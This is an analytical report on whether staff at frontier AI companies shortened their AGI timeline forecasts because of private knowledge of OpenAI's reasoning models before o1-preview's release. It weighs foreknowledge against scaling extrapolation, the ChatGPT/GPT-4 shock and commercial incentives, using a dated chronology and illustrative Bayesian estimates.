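# Whether AI insiders' timeline forecasts already reflected reasoning models before their release

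## Reasoning models and the four explanations to compare

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, after working on it for at least ten months. During those months, and for most of 2023 before them, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were saying publicly that AI might match people at most cognitive work within a few years.

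Some of the people at OpenAI who said this had seen results that the public had not, and those results may have made them confident. But they may also have held the same view for years, because AI had kept improving as developers used more computing power. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have changed their expectations, as they did everyone else's, or their employers' need for capital may have influenced what they said. The question is how much of their confidence each explanation accounts for.

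AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Speakers define it differently, so each forecast has to be read with its speaker's definition. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or something like it, will arrive. An insider is someone who worked at a frontier AI company when making a statement, or who had left one within the past year. In this report, foreknowledge means only private knowledge, before 12 September 2024, that reinforcement-learned reasoning worked.

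### How a reasoning model works

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, a pretraining run takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual approximation for the cost:

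C_train ≈ κND

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and κ is a constant. Doubling both N and D therefore quadruples the computation, or "compute".

Reinforcement learning is part of the refinement stage that follows pretraining. The model produces an output, and the training process scores it and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences, which is how developers made chatbots polite and helpful, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, and they can be used to train long reasoning. The model attempts a problem in many written steps, the training process checks the answer, and habits that led to correct answers grow stronger.

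Those written steps are the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning training immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The better answer used more test-time compute, also called inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training.

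The ideas behind this were almost all public. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model reasons much better if the prompt contains a few worked examples. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model set a record on a standard set of mathematical word problems. The prompt got the model to write out its steps without any extra training.

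The trade-off between training compute and test-time compute was public even earlier. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, on the board game Hex, then varied how many positions each could search before moving. For every tenfold increase in training compute, Jones could cut test-time compute by a factor of about 15 and keep the same playing strength. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, had suggested looking for this trade-off, so at least one senior figure outside OpenAI was thinking about it more than three years before o1-preview.

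But Hex is a small game with exact rules, and AlphaZero searches with an explicit algorithm, so Jones's curves couldn't show whether a general language model would learn to use extra thinking time on problems stated in ordinary words. OpenAI's model did learn this, without a separate search program. *o1 a technical primer* describes it as trained to search implicitly within its own chain of thought. The secret an OpenAI researcher could have held in early 2024 was that experiments had shown the method worked and kept improving with more compute.

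### What OpenAI showed on 12 September 2024

OpenAI presented the evidence in a research post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which compared three models. GPT-4o was the general-purpose model OpenAI had released that May, o1-preview was available to paying users the day the post came out, and o1 was a stronger version still in development. The main test was the AIME, a 15-problem contest for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States.

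| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

People often misquote these numbers. OpenAI's product announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024), compared a score of 83% with 13% for GPT-4o. Both figures match the 64-attempt vote, and the 83% is for the unreleased o1. The released o1-preview solved a little under half the problems on the first try. The research post gives GPT-4o's score as 12% in the main text and 9.3% in the appendix. Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, an entry in the research group's database of models, lists 31% for o1-preview and 6% for OpenAI's May 2024 model on a separate mock version of the contest.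 The absolute scores are lower, but the jump is about as steep.

Two charts in the post mattered more for forecasting than any single score. They plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for thinking time, and in both the points climbed along something close to a straight line. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. In symbols, over the middle of the range,

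accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase buys. Forecasters call a tenfold increase an order of magnitude, or OOM. If b were 15, a figure chosen only for illustration, then 15 more points would take ten times the compute and 30 more points a hundred times.

Readers can find the straight line on such a chart encouraging or discouraging. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) finds it discouraging, because the line means that steady gains take exponentially more compute, and because running an ordinary model thousands of times and keeping the best answer produces a similar curve. OpenAI also printed no numbers on the compute axes, so outsiders could not work out b. The paper's guess is still that o1 does better than repeated sampling. It is also uncertain what the training axis measures. Epoch AI's *How far can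 reasoning models scale* argues that it must show only the compute spent on reasoning training, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 on half-finished pretraining.

The curves were encouraging because they showed two more quantities that a company could increase to get a better model. Until then, the reliable way had been a bigger pretraining run. OpenAI noted that the limits on scaling these quantities differed substantially from the limits on pretraining. This gave people who had feared that pretraining would run out of data or money before reaching AGI good reason to bring their forecasts forward. It gave much less reason to people who already thought pretraining would suffice, a common view at these companies.

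Later models far outperform o1-preview. Epoch AI now ranks it joint 151st of 247 models on the mock contest, where the best score is 100%. Developers now apply reinforcement learning for reasoning to all major general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Knowing this can lead readers to overestimate how much people could foresee from the early results.

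### Three windows

Dates do most of the work in telling the explanations apart, so every statement goes into one of three periods.

The GPT-4 window runs from January to October 2023. ChatGPT was a few weeks old at the start of this window, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. The secrecy window runs from November 2023, when the press first reported an internal OpenAI project named Q* (later Strawberry), to August 2024. The release window starts in September 2024 and has no end date. Statements from the first eleven days of that month, before the release of o1-preview, count as made without public knowledge of the model.

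The November 2023 cutoff is approximate. It marks when outsiders heard of the project, but the work is at least that old, so a few people at OpenAI may have seen promising results during the GPT-4 window. Not everyone at OpenAI learned of them on the day the press did, either. A shift in forecasts that begins in, say, September 2023 would therefore be hard to classify, though a forecast from 2021 would not be.

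### Four explanations of short timelines

#### Foreknowledge

On this account, people at OpenAI saw reasoning work, concluded that a major obstacle had gone, and moved their forecasts earlier. This shift should appear at OpenAI while the work was still secret, but not at companies that lacked the result. When o1-preview came out, the same people should have changed their forecasts little, since they already knew about the result.

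In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck estimates that the information from a job inside an AI company is currently about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Buck treats o1 as one of the big exceptions, a much better model that OpenAI kept to itself for ten months. Foreknowledge is therefore a serious candidate explanation here, even if insiders usually know little that matters.

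The same post gives two reasons to expect an unclear pattern. Companies compartmentalise, so an OpenAI employee in another department may have known no more than the public. Information also spreads between companies. Buck reports getting good information about one company from friends at another, and has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If rumours reached Anthropic in early 2024, a shift in forecasts at both companies would not rule out foreknowledge. Competitors could also have discovered the method independently.

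If OpenAI staff barely revised their forecasts when o1 was released, that would also be ambiguous evidence. Outsiders might not have revised theirs much either, because chain of thought was an old idea and they had already allowed for something like o1. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* raises that possibility for public forecasting platforms. The evidence would be strong only if outsiders revised sharply while OpenAI staff did not.

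#### Extrapolation of scaling

Scaling laws describe the measured tendency of a model's prediction error to fall along a smooth curve as parameters, data and training compute grow. Kaplan, Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive) and colleagues published the best-known ones for language models in 2020. Someone who trusts these curves can project the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted upward for better algorithms, and estimate when models should be good enough. This requires no secret information, but it does require a belief about how much effective compute is enough.

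If this explains short timelines, people at different companies should give similar dates, since they were reading the same curves and many had once been colleagues. They should also have given those dates before 2023.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of past AI forecasts, separates forecasts that treat AI as a matter of grind, meaning money and steady work, from forecasts that depend on an insight nobody has had yet. People predict grind fairly well but insight badly, and a forecaster who relies on grind needs to argue that no insight is missing. Extrapolation assumes that grind is enough. Foreknowledge matters most to someone who thought an insight was missing and then saw a colleague find it.

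The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, because a forecaster who expects a gain looks much like one who knows about it. Someone extrapolating compute may also expect, without having seen it done, that developers will find ways to draw out abilities a model already has, by giving it tools or letting it think longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, called such changes "unhobbling".

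Selection can also produce early dates. As Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University has pointed out, people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so the companies fill up with optimists whatever the evidence. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median researcher working specifically on AGI was about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers, though it notes that expertise might explain part of the gap. Like extrapolation, selection is an explanation based on older beliefs, in this case ones people held before they took the job. It explains a standing difference between insiders and everyone else, but not a change in early 2024.

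#### The public shock of ChatGPT and GPT-4

Insiders may have changed their minds for the same reason as the public. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and anyone could see that they did things few people had expected so soon. If this explains the change, outsiders' forecasts should also have shifted in early 2023, by comparable amounts.

By Buck's account, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so the model surprised its staff in 2022, before the public saw it. This was inside knowledge, but it falls outside foreknowledge as defined here because GPT-4 was an ordinary large pretrained model. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it. An OpenAI employee who sounded more confident in February 2023 than a year earlier therefore had at least two reasons unrelated to reasoning models.

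#### Incentives

AI companies need to raise enormous sums, and forecasting imminent AGI helps them do it. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), an AFP report, quotes Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt saying that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thinks that even warnings of danger serve this purpose, because they present the company as the only one fit to handle the technology.

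If incentives drive the forecasts, insiders should make bolder statements near an investment round than at other times, and bolder ones to investors than to colleagues. Junior staff with little to gain from bold forecasts should sound more cautious than chief executives. A short timeline that someone states to their own disadvantage, for instance while resigning, fits this explanation poorly.

The incentive explanation has limits. A precise near date is a poor advertisement because it can be proven wrong in public within a few years. People also come to believe what their work rewards them for believing, so an incentive can shape a forecast without anyone being insincere. And during the secrecy window, OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its findings quiet, which may have made its informed employees vaguer.

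#### Overlap

All four explanations can be true of one person. Someone might have joined OpenAI in 2020 out of trust in scaling, shortened their forecast after first using GPT-4, seen early reasoning results in 2024 as confirmation, and then repeated the forecast most prominently in the month of a funding round. Dated evidence can limit how much each explanation contributed. If a person's target date was 2027 in both 2021 and the summer of 2024, foreknowledge can explain little except perhaps greater certainty.

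### How to read a forecast

Armstrong and Sotala recommend reducing a prediction to something checkable and making its hidden assumptions explicit. For timelines, that means identifying the definition, the date, the probability and the reasons.

Definitions of AGI differ enough to move a forecast by years. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a question on AGI whose median answer was 50 years away as recently as 2020. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the question's four conditions are stricter than what many people mean by AGI, because they include general robotic abilities, but also laxer, because they leave out long-running independent work and new scientific insight. An insider who says "AGI by 2027" and means software that can do remote office work may not disagree with a forecaster who says 2033 and means a system that can also control robots.

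People state a forecast's date either as a target date, which is the calendar year it points to, or as a horizon, which is the number of years from the statement to that year. For example, a forecaster who told an interviewer every January that AGI was three years away would be pointing to 2026 in 2023, 2027 in 2024, and 2028 in 2025. The horizon stays the same while the target slips by a year every year, and each interview taken alone sounds equally urgent. If a colleague said "five years" in March 2023 and "four years" in March 2024, a journalist would report shrinking timelines, even though both statements point to 2028. A forecast has moved toward earlier AGI only if its horizon has shrunk by more than the time that has passed.

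Some forecasters habitually predict the same number of years ahead, whenever they make the forecast. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that Elon Musk put fully autonomous driving about a year away in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, and suspects other technology executives of the same habit. Among older AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 they classed as expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. They also found that experts and non-experts predict alike, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong redid the analysis, he still found clustering in most groups, with 54% of AGI researchers' forecasts and 36% of all forecasts falling 10 to 25 years ahead. Such clustering is weaker evidence of a habit than one person repeatedly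 predicting "three years", because the forecasts come from different people in different decades.

Speakers most often leave out the probability. Barfield quotes Amodei as saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026", which gives the early end of a range and is compatible with a much later best guess. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, so someone with those beliefs could honestly name either year as their forecast. When a speaker says only "could" or "might", the statement doesn't give a median, so comparing it with someone else's median would create a false disagreement.

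The reasons forecasters give are the most direct evidence of which explanation applies. A speaker who cites the growth of compute is extrapolating, and one who describes the first hour with GPT-4 is reporting a shock. Foreknowledge is harder to identify because the people who had it were not free to give it as their reason. A confident forecast with no argument is very weak evidence of foreknowledge because, according to Grace's correction, several people in the old data set gave reasons on one occasion and none on another.

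### What one short timeline is worth

Suppose an OpenAI researcher said in spring 2024 that AGI was probably less than five years away, and nobody outside the company knows whether the researcher had seen the reasoning results. How much should the statement change outsiders' opinion on whether the researcher had seen them?

Bayes' rule gives the answer once three numbers are in place, all of them invented here. Let the odds beforehand be even, a 50% chance that the researcher had seen the results. Let someone who had seen them voice a short timeline with probability 0.9. Let someone who had not do so with probability 0.7, which is high because OpenAI was full of people who already expected AGI soon. Then

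P(seen | short timeline) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The statement raises the estimate only from 50% to about 56%, because the researcher would probably have said the same thing either way. For someone at another company, with a prior chance of perhaps 10%, the same statement raises the estimate to only 12.5%.

A long timeline would have been more informative than a short one. The probability of not voicing a short timeline is 0.1 for someone who had seen the results and 0.3 for someone who had not, so not voicing one lowers the probability that a person had seen them from 50% to 25%. Sceptics inside OpenAI therefore deserve more attention than they usually get.

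Collecting more statements helps less than one might hope. It takes nine team members with short timelines to raise the probability that the whole team had seen the results from 50% to above 90%. That figure holds only if each member speaks independently, which colleagues who share an office and read the same forecasts do not do.

A change in someone's forecast is better evidence of inside knowledge than a short timeline alone. Suppose informed people moved their target dates earlier during the secrecy window with probability 0.6, and uninformed people with probability 0.2. One such move would then raise the probability that a person was informed from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented too, but the ratio can plausibly be much larger than 0.9 to 0.7, because a standing belief in scaling explains a short timeline but not why it shortened that winter.

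Even if we knew that the researcher had seen the results, we would not know whether that was why the researcher was confident. If informed and uninformed people were otherwise alike, and nobody gave up a short timeline because of the results, about 70 of every 90 informed people who voice a short timeline in this example would have voiced it anyway. The other 20, or 22%, voiced one because they had seen the results.

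## What OpenAI staff knew before September 2024

Several OpenAI researchers have said when they first saw reasoning working, so we no longer have to rely entirely on invented probabilities to estimate who knew what. But they said this after o1-preview came out, when they had a success to explain. There are press reports from before the release, but their sources are anonymous.

Each item in the chronology below therefore has one of four grades, based on its source. A company record is something OpenAI published. Named testimony comes from someone who worked there and speaks under their own name, usually after the events. An anonymous report is a journalist's account from unnamed sources, and a rumour has no traceable source.

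| Date | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A new researcher shows colleagues that GPT-3 solves more problems if the prompt asks it to think first | Named testimony, with slides from the time |
| 2021 | Ilya Sutskever and others work on reinforcement learning for language models | Named testimony |
| 2021 | This work has the code name GPT-Zero | Rumour |
| Late 2021 | OpenAI publishes a system that writes 100 answers to a maths problem and picks the best | Company record |
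| From about spring 2022 | Hunter Lightman works on making models better at mathematics | Named testimony |
| May 2023 | OpenAI publishes a paper on checking solutions step by step | Company record |
| June 2023 | Noam Brown announces a search for general reasoning methods | Named testimony, public at the time |
| During 2023 | An internal system solves maths problems it has not seen before | Anonymous report |
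| October or November 2023 | Brown becomes convinced that the method works | Named testimony |
| 22 November 2023 | The press reveals the name Q* | Anonymous report |
| July and August 2024 | The press describes a project named Strawberry | Anonymous report |

### Early work, from 2021 to mid-2023

Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. At an online event that OpenAI hosted in October 2024, he showed slides from one of his first research meetings there. In one example, GPT-3 had to calculate the total weight of 29 bags of potatoes sold in the morning and 17 sold in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. It answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When prompted to think first, it worked out the morning and afternoon weights separately and added them to get the correct answer, 322 kilograms. Parascandolo also plotted GPT-3's performance on maths problems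 against the number of attempts. Adding an instruction such as "think step by step" improved performance a lot.

At least one person at OpenAI was using chain-of-thought prompting before Google researchers published their paper on it in January 2022. But the technique was fragile. The model could not think for long, and OpenAI could not easily train it on examples of good thinking because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo says many people hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning, but OpenAI did not achieve this until later.

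The name GPT-Zero has much weaker support. It comes from the hosts of a June 2025 Latent Space podcast episode, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, who call it an unconfirmed rumour about a project led by Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Their guest Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, did not confirm the name, but he said that Sutskever and others had been working on reinforcement learning at the time, with some success, and that the later reasoning work built on theirs. Brown joined OpenAI in 2023, so he did not witness this himself, though he says he has read internal documents setting out Sutskever's thinking from 2021 and 2022.

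OpenAI published part of its work on mathematics. *The real research behind the wild rumors* (2023), from the newsletter Understanding AI, recounts that the company released a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems in late 2021, along with a method for solving them. One model wrote 100 step-by-step answers to each problem, a second model, the verifier, rated them, and the system returned the highest-rated answer. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times its size without a verifier. The method used more test-time compute in place of a larger model, and it was public three years before o1.

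Lightman joined a few months after that. Soon after the release, he said in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, that he had been at the company for about two and a half years, which puts his start in about spring 2022, and that he had spent most of that time on mathematics. Another OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that a mathematics team there was called MathGen, which is probably the same group or its successor.

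The May 2023 paper dealt with harder problems, and its verifier judged every step instead of the whole solution. This worked better but was expensive. OpenAI had no good automatic way to check intermediate steps, so it hired people to rate 800,000 of them across 75,000 solutions. Understanding AI concluded that any breakthrough in automatic checking must have come in the months after the paper. That inference is a little loose, since a company can publish older work while already running a better experiment, but it matches the date Brown later gave.

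Brown joined OpenAI from Meta in mid-2023. He had built the first program to beat the best human players at poker, and then one that played Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate alliances. In June he said publicly that he would try to make the reasoning methods from these games "truly general". He warned that answers might become 1,000 times slower and more costly, but thought people would accept that for a new cancer drug. OpenAI's interest in test-time compute was therefore public in 2023, though outsiders did not know whether it would produce results.

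### The result of autumn 2023 and the reports about Q*

Brown told Latent Space that by about October or November 2023 he was convinced that OpenAI had "very conclusive signs of life" and that reasoning would be a big deal. This is the most useful date in the chronology because it marks when someone at the centre of the work says he went from hoping to knowing. He gave the date from memory about a year and a half later. He also described the progress as gradual, with weaker signs before the strong ones, so someone else on the project could reasonably put the moment a few months earlier.

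The press reports fit Brown's date. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman, the technology news site The Information reported a breakthrough named Q*, a system that could solve maths problems it had not seen before. Reuters published a similar story and said Q* did maths at the level of grade-school students, well below the high-school contest problems that o1 later solved. The journalists seem to have heard about an early experiment, so saying that OpenAI "had o1" in November 2023 overstates what its staff knew then.

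Even the link between Q* and o1 is partly inference. Brown has confirmed that the project was called Strawberry, but in the Sequoia Capital interview a host brought up Q*, in a joke about code names. Most people treat Q* and o1 as one line of work because the dates and subject match closely.

Outsiders guessed the general direction within days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Q* was probably an attempt at planning and pointed out that OpenAI had hired Brown. Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI was combining language models with the kind of search used in DeepMind's AlphaGo, ideally with reinforcement learning as well. It was right about reinforcement learning but only half right about search, since o1 searches within its own chain of thought. None of these guesses came with a score or a scaling curve, so forecasters could not learn from them how well the method worked.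 Understanding AI also doubted that Q* was the crucial step to AGI.

Reuters also reported that before the board fired Altman, several OpenAI employees wrote to it about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters could not obtain the letter. If it exists, it would be the best evidence that people inside the company saw the 2023 result as a leap toward dangerous AI. If the board acted on it, the directors must have thought so too.

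Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, explains Altman's firing without reference to Q*. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever gave similar reasons in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so his motive dated back to 2022, well before Brown's signs of life.

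One part of the memo is indirectly connected to the reasoning work because it concerns Jakub Pachocki, who later helped lead o1. But Sutskever's complaint there was that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. The trial adds no dated document on Q* to the chronology. Its evidence weakens the theory that a research result led to the firing, but doesn't establish whether anyone sent the letter.

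### Strawberry, and the people who worked on it

By the summer of 2024, some information about the model was becoming public. Reuters reported on Strawberry in July. In August, R&D World described press accounts of a model that could solve complex word puzzles, answer questions about marketing strategy and might be released that autumn. OpenAI was reportedly also using it to write training data for a future model named Orion. Altman's post about strawberries on 7 August prompted more speculation. A person outside OpenAI who shortened their timeline in August 2024 could have been reacting to these reports, so the last two months of the secrecy window are less useful than the first eight for comparing OpenAI with other companies.

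Around this time, people online were mocking language models for failing to count the letter r in "strawberry". Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team feared someone had leaked the project's name, Strawberry, but as far as they know it was a coincidence. Lightman said the name came about because someone was eating strawberries when the group had to choose one.

The number of employees who had seen the results is harder to establish. OpenAI's list of o1 contributors names 21 people as foundational, including Sutskever, Brown, Lightman, Parascandolo and Ilge Akkaya. It adds seven research leaders and nearly fifty core contributors, and it credits Altman, Greg Brockman and Mira Murati among the executives. The list gives no dates, so a core contributor may have joined the project in December 2023 or in June 2024. Employees in other departments may also have heard about the results informally.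 Sutskever left in May 2024, so his contributions came before then.

### Conviction before the result and after it

The Sequoia Capital hosts asked Brown, Lightman and Akkaya whether they had always believed the project would work, and got three different answers.

Brown said OpenAI's leaders had been convinced that "something in this direction had to work", and that they kept funding the research after early setbacks. But the path was never clear, and much of the work failed. Leaders could have held this conviction in 2021 or 2022 without any result to support it. It may have shortened their timelines, but it does not count as foreknowledge, because a director at another company could have believed the same thing after reading the same public papers.

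Lightman, who had spent years trying to teach language models mathematics, was less sure. His team had built several specialised systems to do this. After a number of fixes, a model it trained with the new method scored higher than all of them on the maths tests. The researchers read the model's chains of thought and saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and step back to look for a better route, which they called backtracking. Lightman had not expected this, because a language model only predicts one token after another. He said he realised then that he had to update his views.

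Brown thinks he was persuaded at about the same time. The team had discussed at length how to get a model to notice its mistakes or try a second approach. Eventually it tried the simplest thing, at least as a baseline, letting the model think for longer, and the model started doing both without anyone designing it to. This gave forecasters more reason to expect broad progress than the test score alone. Improvements to a specialised maths system may be limited to maths, but a general method that beats such systems and gets better with more thinking time might work on other subjects too, and the company can improve it by spending more.

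Akkaya, a foundational contributor to o1 who had been at OpenAI for five and a half years, said the reasoning approach was not obvious "for the longest time". Akkaya had joined to work on robotics, believing at the time that robots were the way to AGI. If someone so close to the work doubted the approach for years, it would be rash to assume that every confident OpenAI employee in early 2023 was acting on secret knowledge of it.

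Brown told Latent Space that even after the early results, colleagues argued over whether reasoning was a big deal and whether it would generalise. OpenAI was short of compute in 2023, so any compute for the reasoning work had to be taken from other projects. Many of the researchers were also interested in reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of training data before compute, and wanted models that could learn more from less data. A researcher with that aim might have been pleased with the early results without concluding that AGI was closer.

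Brown also describes a colleague who knew of the Strawberry models but thought OpenAI was making too much of them, and who left for a competitor before the release. When o1 came out, people at the competitor were alarmed and changed their research plans to focus on reasoning. The former colleague decided that it mattered only after that. The story is second-hand and names nobody, but it weakens any argument that assumes people who had seen the results therefore had a reason for short timelines.

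It also lowers the value of a short timeline as evidence. The earlier example gave people who had seen the results a 0.9 chance of voicing one, against 0.7 for everyone else. If some informed people shrugged the results off, the first number might be 0.8. Then

P(seen | short timeline) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 53%

which is hardly more than the 50% the example began with.

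By September 2024 the team had few doubts left about the direction but was unsure how the public would react. Brown said there was a big debate inside the company about whether people would be disappointed that o1 was not better at everything. He also wondered whether anyone would see why the chart of accuracy against thinking time mattered, and was surprised that so many did. So at least some people at OpenAI thought they knew something important that others might miss even after seeing it.

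### What ten months of secrecy were worth

In a May 2026 Redwood Research post with Anders, Buck Shlegeris estimates that working at a frontier AI company would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing now what he would otherwise know about 2.5 months later. This method limits how far the estimate applies here. Shlegeris already talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours, so an ordinary member of the public would gain more from the job. He also thinks that becoming a technical employee would close more than half of the knowledge gap between someone like him and the company's chief executive.

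Shlegeris rates secrets about algorithms as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge, with three exceptions. The first is reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The second is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before DeepMind published them. The third is that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains, which Shlegeris thinks OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders. Inside knowledge can therefore lengthen a timeline as well as shorten it.

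OpenAI released o1 ten months after the first reports about Q*, which is four times the estimated lead that insiders have over the public in 2026. Shlegeris thinks competition now forces companies to release models soon after training them, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4, so employees in 2023 probably knew about new models further in advance than employees do now.

In November 2023, Brown and his colleagues had a promising experiment and were arguing about how much computing power to give it. They did not yet have the scores and scaling charts of September 2024, so describing them as ten months ahead of the public overstates what they knew then. Their advantage must have grown as the models improved during 2024, though no public record shows how quickly.

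### Noam Brown's change of timeline

Brown is the clearest example of someone whose forecast this work changed. In late 2021, before Brown joined OpenAI, Sutskever asked him over a meal how far away AGI was. According to Latent Space, Brown answered that it was "quite far away", because someone would first have to find a very general method of reasoning.

Brown's argument for this came from poker, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, where letting a program think before it acted had improved it as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. Language models had no comparable way to use thinking time. Brown expected them to improve as companies scaled up pretraining by a few more orders of magnitude, but he thought scaling would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence.

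If a large training run costs roughly $100 million, a model 1,000 times bigger would cost $100 billion to train on the same amount of text, and one 100,000 times bigger would cost $10 trillion. A general reasoning method would be worth more than any training run a company could pay for if language models could gain as much from thinking as game programs did. Brown considered finding such a method a big open research question and expected it to take a long time.

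The figure usually attached to the story, more than a decade, comes from an earlier telling in the Unsupervised Learning episode *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* (2024), recorded the day before the full version of o1 came out. According to TubeGraph's machine-written summary of the episode, Brown said he had told Sutskever that AGI would take over a decade, and that the problem he had expected to take at least that long was largely solved in two or three years. The summary is a weaker source for his exact wording than the 2025 transcript, which contains no number. But "two or three years" fits the chronology, since the signs of life came about two years after late 2021 and the release came nearly three years after.

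More than a decade from late 2021 means after 2031. If the reasoning problem was going to take ten years and took at most three, it was solved at least seven years early. Brown's date for AGI would have moved by the same amount only if no other obstacle would have lasted as long. According to the same summary, he thinks other research problems remain, but none harder than those already solved. It is therefore uncertain how many years his forecast moved. He also uses AGI and superintelligence almost interchangeably in this story, and a forecast for one may not hold for the other.

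Brown is recalling a private conversation three years later, which is a reason for caution. People who misremember their forecasts usually make themselves look more prescient, but Brown says he was "convinced incorrectly" that the problem would take a long time, which makes his story more believable. One reason for doubt is that, in his story, the field was missing programs that think before they act, which he has spent his career working on. His two tellings agree on the argument, but the second adds little evidence because both come from him.

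His public post from June 2023 is a better check because he wrote it before the early promising results. In it he treats a general method as undiscovered but hugely valuable if found, which matches the belief attributed to him in the story. But he gives no date for AGI, so the post cannot confirm that he once thought AGI was more than ten years away.

It is also unclear from these accounts when Brown changed his mind. Between the meal and the autumn of 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Brown took a job there. He told Latent Space that reasoning training needs a capable model to start from and would have gained almost nothing with GPT-2. So GPT-4 alone could have given him a reason to expect the problem to be solved sooner, before he had seen anything secret. A forecast he made in mid-2023 would help separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of anything secret he saw, but he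 has only described his views at the meal and in the autumn of 2023.

Even so, Brown had identified the obstacle in advance, and by his account OpenAI overcame it much sooner than he expected. This very likely affected his forecast. In the same conversation, Sutskever agreed with Brown that pretraining would not be enough, but he thought the missing method might not be that hard to find. People at OpenAI were already looking for it, and when they found it, he had much less reason than Brown to change his timeline.

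## What insiders forecast before 2023

Brown dates OpenAI's first conclusive signs of reasoning to the autumn of 2023, so those signs cannot explain a short timeline from 2009, 2017 or 2021. Several people who later led or worked at the frontier companies had formed their views by then. We have texts from the time for some of them, but only recollections for others, told after the forecasts had started to look accurate.

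### Shane Legg's 2028

The oldest forecast, and one of the best documented, is Shane Legg's. In December 2009 Legg, then a researcher at University College London and a year later a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted on his blog that human-level AI would arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), a blog post from the same month, quotes long passages of the prediction, so its wording was recorded at the time.

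Legg expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ calculations a second to be common by 2020, and concluded that the remaining obstacle would probably be algorithms rather than computing power. He thought the brain combined a reinforcement learning system, which neuroscientists partly understood, with a cortex, which they did not. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build generative models (models that learn to produce data like their training data) good enough to do the cortex's job. OpenAI later made o1 in roughly this way, by applying reinforcement learning to a large generative model. But Legg mentioned neither language models nor long written reasoning, so he probably did not foresee them.

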